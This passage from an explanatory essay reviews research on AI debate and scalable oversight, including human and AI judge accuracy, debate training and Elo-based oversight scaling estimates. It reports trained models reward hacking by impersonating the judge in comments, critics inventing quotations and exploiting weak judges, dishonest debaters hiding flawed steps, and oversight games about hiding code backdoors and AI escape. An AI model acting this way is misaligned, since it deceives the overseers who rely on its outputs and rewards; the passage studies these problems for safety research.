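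In these experiments the debaters could quote a text that the judge had not read. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed this advantage by using problems in mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate still did somewhat better than consultancy, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters giving the judge missing information, as Bob does when he quotes the line in the contract about the annual fee.

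In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people. They wrote 100 questions on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, each with one true and one false answer. One question asked whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed, which made the false answer more attractive. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. The researchers also gave the same debates to AI judges.

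| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

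The gain for people is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but their final score is not clearly better than guessing. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, which gives the final score a margin of error of about ten points, a range that includes 50%. These participants started below 50%, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would also have raised their score. Some evidence against this explanation is that, in a pooled sample, participants who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that debate weakens false beliefs than that it leads people to true ones.

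Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start from a true or a false general view. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate moved judges further toward the view they started with, raising accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% for those given the true view and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% for those given the false one. Debate improved the accuracy of some other models that started from the false view, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

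Discussion among judges had mixed effects. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of three copies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (25.8% versus 17.7%). In panels of different models, this pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. If these results carry over, the team of copies of one person used in amplification may lack the variety that makes discussion useful.

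Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the baseline, the solver defended its own solution and there was no critic. Each judge's score was the average of how well it recognized correct solutions and how well it recognized incorrect ones. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made little difference (+1.4 and −0.2 points).

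In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues' post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026, updated in June) adds mathematics problems and concludes that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule. If the rule holds, though, each round of iterated oversight needs a critic better than the judge and a judge good enough to check the critic, which limits how far apart their abilities can be.

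### Training on the assisted verdicts

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train systems, so the more important question is what a system learns from the verdicts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained language models to win debates. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training never used the correct answers. Training models to persuade the judge as lone advocates did not produce a similar gain.

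Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured whether the trained system itself got better at its task. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right, and its judgments determined the reward. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which wrote a short objection before the judge decided. The critic received whatever reward the solver did not.

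Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for instance by writing comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge. This kind of trick appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained with an automatic answer checker. The gain over the baseline was small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

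The critic also caused problems. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, which impressed the judge, so the researchers limited its objections to 150 words. They note that this limit also keeps an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but only successful attacks earned reward, and it learned to nitpick. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason before deciding, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply partly offset this. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026, the solver became more accurate even though the critic had learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

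Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to convince the judge of the truth. They rewarded it when the judge correctly decided whether a solution was right. The model learned this slowly, although another model trained only to classify the solutions learned to do so accurately. Iterated oversight needs models that can both know the correct answer and get a weaker judge to accept it, and these are different skills.

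### Flaws that nobody can locate

Around 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues had people debate physics questions and found that an honest critic may be unable to help. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the opponent might be sure that the conclusion was false without knowing which step was wrong.

In the prime number example, Bob can always say which half of the range Alice has miscounted. Now suppose her argument has 100 steps, each of which looks 99% certain to both Bob and the judge. If errors occur independently, the chance that every step is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The judge would therefore have reason to doubt the argument, but no more reason than to doubt a sound argument of the same length. If Bob attacks a step at random, it will almost certainly be a correct one.

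Theorists designed the prover-estimator form of debate to remove the advantage of this tactic. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises the further difficulty that existing theory addresses whether a judge can confirm a correct answer, but not whether training would teach a model to produce one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that, instead of competing, models cooperate to narrow their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. Judges would then not have to resist persuasion, but the models would still have to find the point they disagree about, which Bob can't do.

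### Weak supervisors and repeated rounds

Some researchers have studied supervisors who get no help. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, for instance GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. The strong model could become more accurate than its supervisor. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the effect was larger when training encouraged the strong model to favor its own predictions, and with bootstrapping, in which each model supervises a somewhat stronger one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) cautions that such methods are still far from recovering everything the strong model can do. Its method ignores the weak labels on questions the strong model already seems able to answer correctly.

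These methods treat the supervisor's labels as evidence that the student may overrule, which plain RLHF does not. In the loan example, a model that already understood annual fees could reject the hurried raters' verdict. Moral questions are harder, because the student might overrule its supervisors when they are right. Burns and colleagues could compare the strong model's answers with the correct ones, but nobody has a set of correct answers for checking whether a strong model's moral leanings are better than its raters'.

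Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what would happen if each overseen system went on to oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to thwart the other's oversight. The games were debate, the party game Mafia, hiding and finding a backdoor in computer code, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company. They gave each model a rating as overseer and as opponent, using the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

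p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the overseer's rating and H the opponent's. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. For several rounds, they multiplied the chances of winning each round, since a single failure would spoil the chain.

Suppose a system is 800 points above its overseer in general ability, overseers have a 400-point advantage in the game when the two sides are equally able, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. The developers can have the overseer supervise the system directly, or they can build intermediate systems spaced at equal intervals of ability between the two.

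| Number of steps | Rating difference at each step, H − G | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 | 85% | 27% |

Dividing the ability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees into smaller steps helps until there are so many steps that their small risks add up. Even the best plan fails two times out of three. In a game that favors neither side at equal ability, extra steps only lower the overseer's chance of success. With a gap of 400 Elo points, that chance would be 9% in one step and 6% in two.

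For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the ratings from the real games gave success rates of 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game, 9.4% for the role-play and 51.7% for debate. A judge who chose a side at random would win half of the debates, so the debate figure is close to chance. All the rates fell as the overseen system became stronger. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated only single steps, and that an error in one step could affect the next. They also had to prompt the models to be deceptive, and a system that had learned to deceive might behave differently.

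Nobody appears to have published a training run that repeated assisted oversight over several rounds, with each trained system helping people judge the next. The bootstrapping by Burns and colleagues comes closest, but the supervisors had no assistants. Kenton and colleagues kept the same judge throughout. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2025 that iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling had not yet been tested on realistic tasks. So nobody seems to have measured whether errors shrink or accumulate from round to round.

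### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all of these experiments need a known answer, so they test two of Yudkowsky's conditions, that people "knew more" and "thought faster". In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a critic could show the judge an input on which a program failed, but no such counterexample exists for the question of whether to tell a friend that her partner is cheating. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges would find it much harder on subjective questions to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering. An earlier study by Carro and colleagues used subjective questions and found that taking turns in a debate can bias the judge towards whoever speaks second.

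None of these experiments tests whether people's values change after reflection. Carro and colleagues came closest because they recorded people changing their minds, though about facts rather than values.

An experiment on values could ask whether restaurants should be allowed to boil lobsters alive. Participants would give a quick verdict and say in advance what kinds of reasons they would want to be persuaded by. The researchers would then randomly assign them to four groups. The first would only answer again a month later, to show how often people change their verdicts for no particular reason. The second would read a summary of what biologists know about pain in lobsters. The third would read the same summary and discuss the question with other participants over several evenings, and the fourth would read it and follow a debate between AI systems. If the third and fourth groups changed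 their verdicts more than the second, the facts about lobsters would not easily explain the difference. Participants might have come to give more or less weight to an animal's suffering.

If 15% of people change their verdict without discussion and 30% change it with discussion, about 120 people per group would be enough to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total would be close to the number Carro and colleagues recruited.

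Telling reflection from persuasion would be harder. The researchers could sometimes give one side of the debate a weaker model. If verdicts followed the stronger debater whichever side it took, the participants would have been responding to skill. The researchers could also return after six months, show participants their first verdict and the reasons they had endorsed in advance, and ask whether they still thought the change was an improvement. A yes would not be conclusive, since people may approve of whatever changed them, as Carlsmith's convert to egoism does.

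Finally, the researchers could fit one reward model to the quick verdicts and another to the later ones, then compare how the two score answers to questions that no participant had discussed, such as how to kill crabs or octopuses. This would show whether a reward model can learn a changed value or only a changed opinion about lobsters. They could also vary the order of the arguments. If most participants who heard the case for a ban first ended up supporting it, and most of the others opposed it, the developers would have to choose an order, and the reward model would learn whichever view that order produced.
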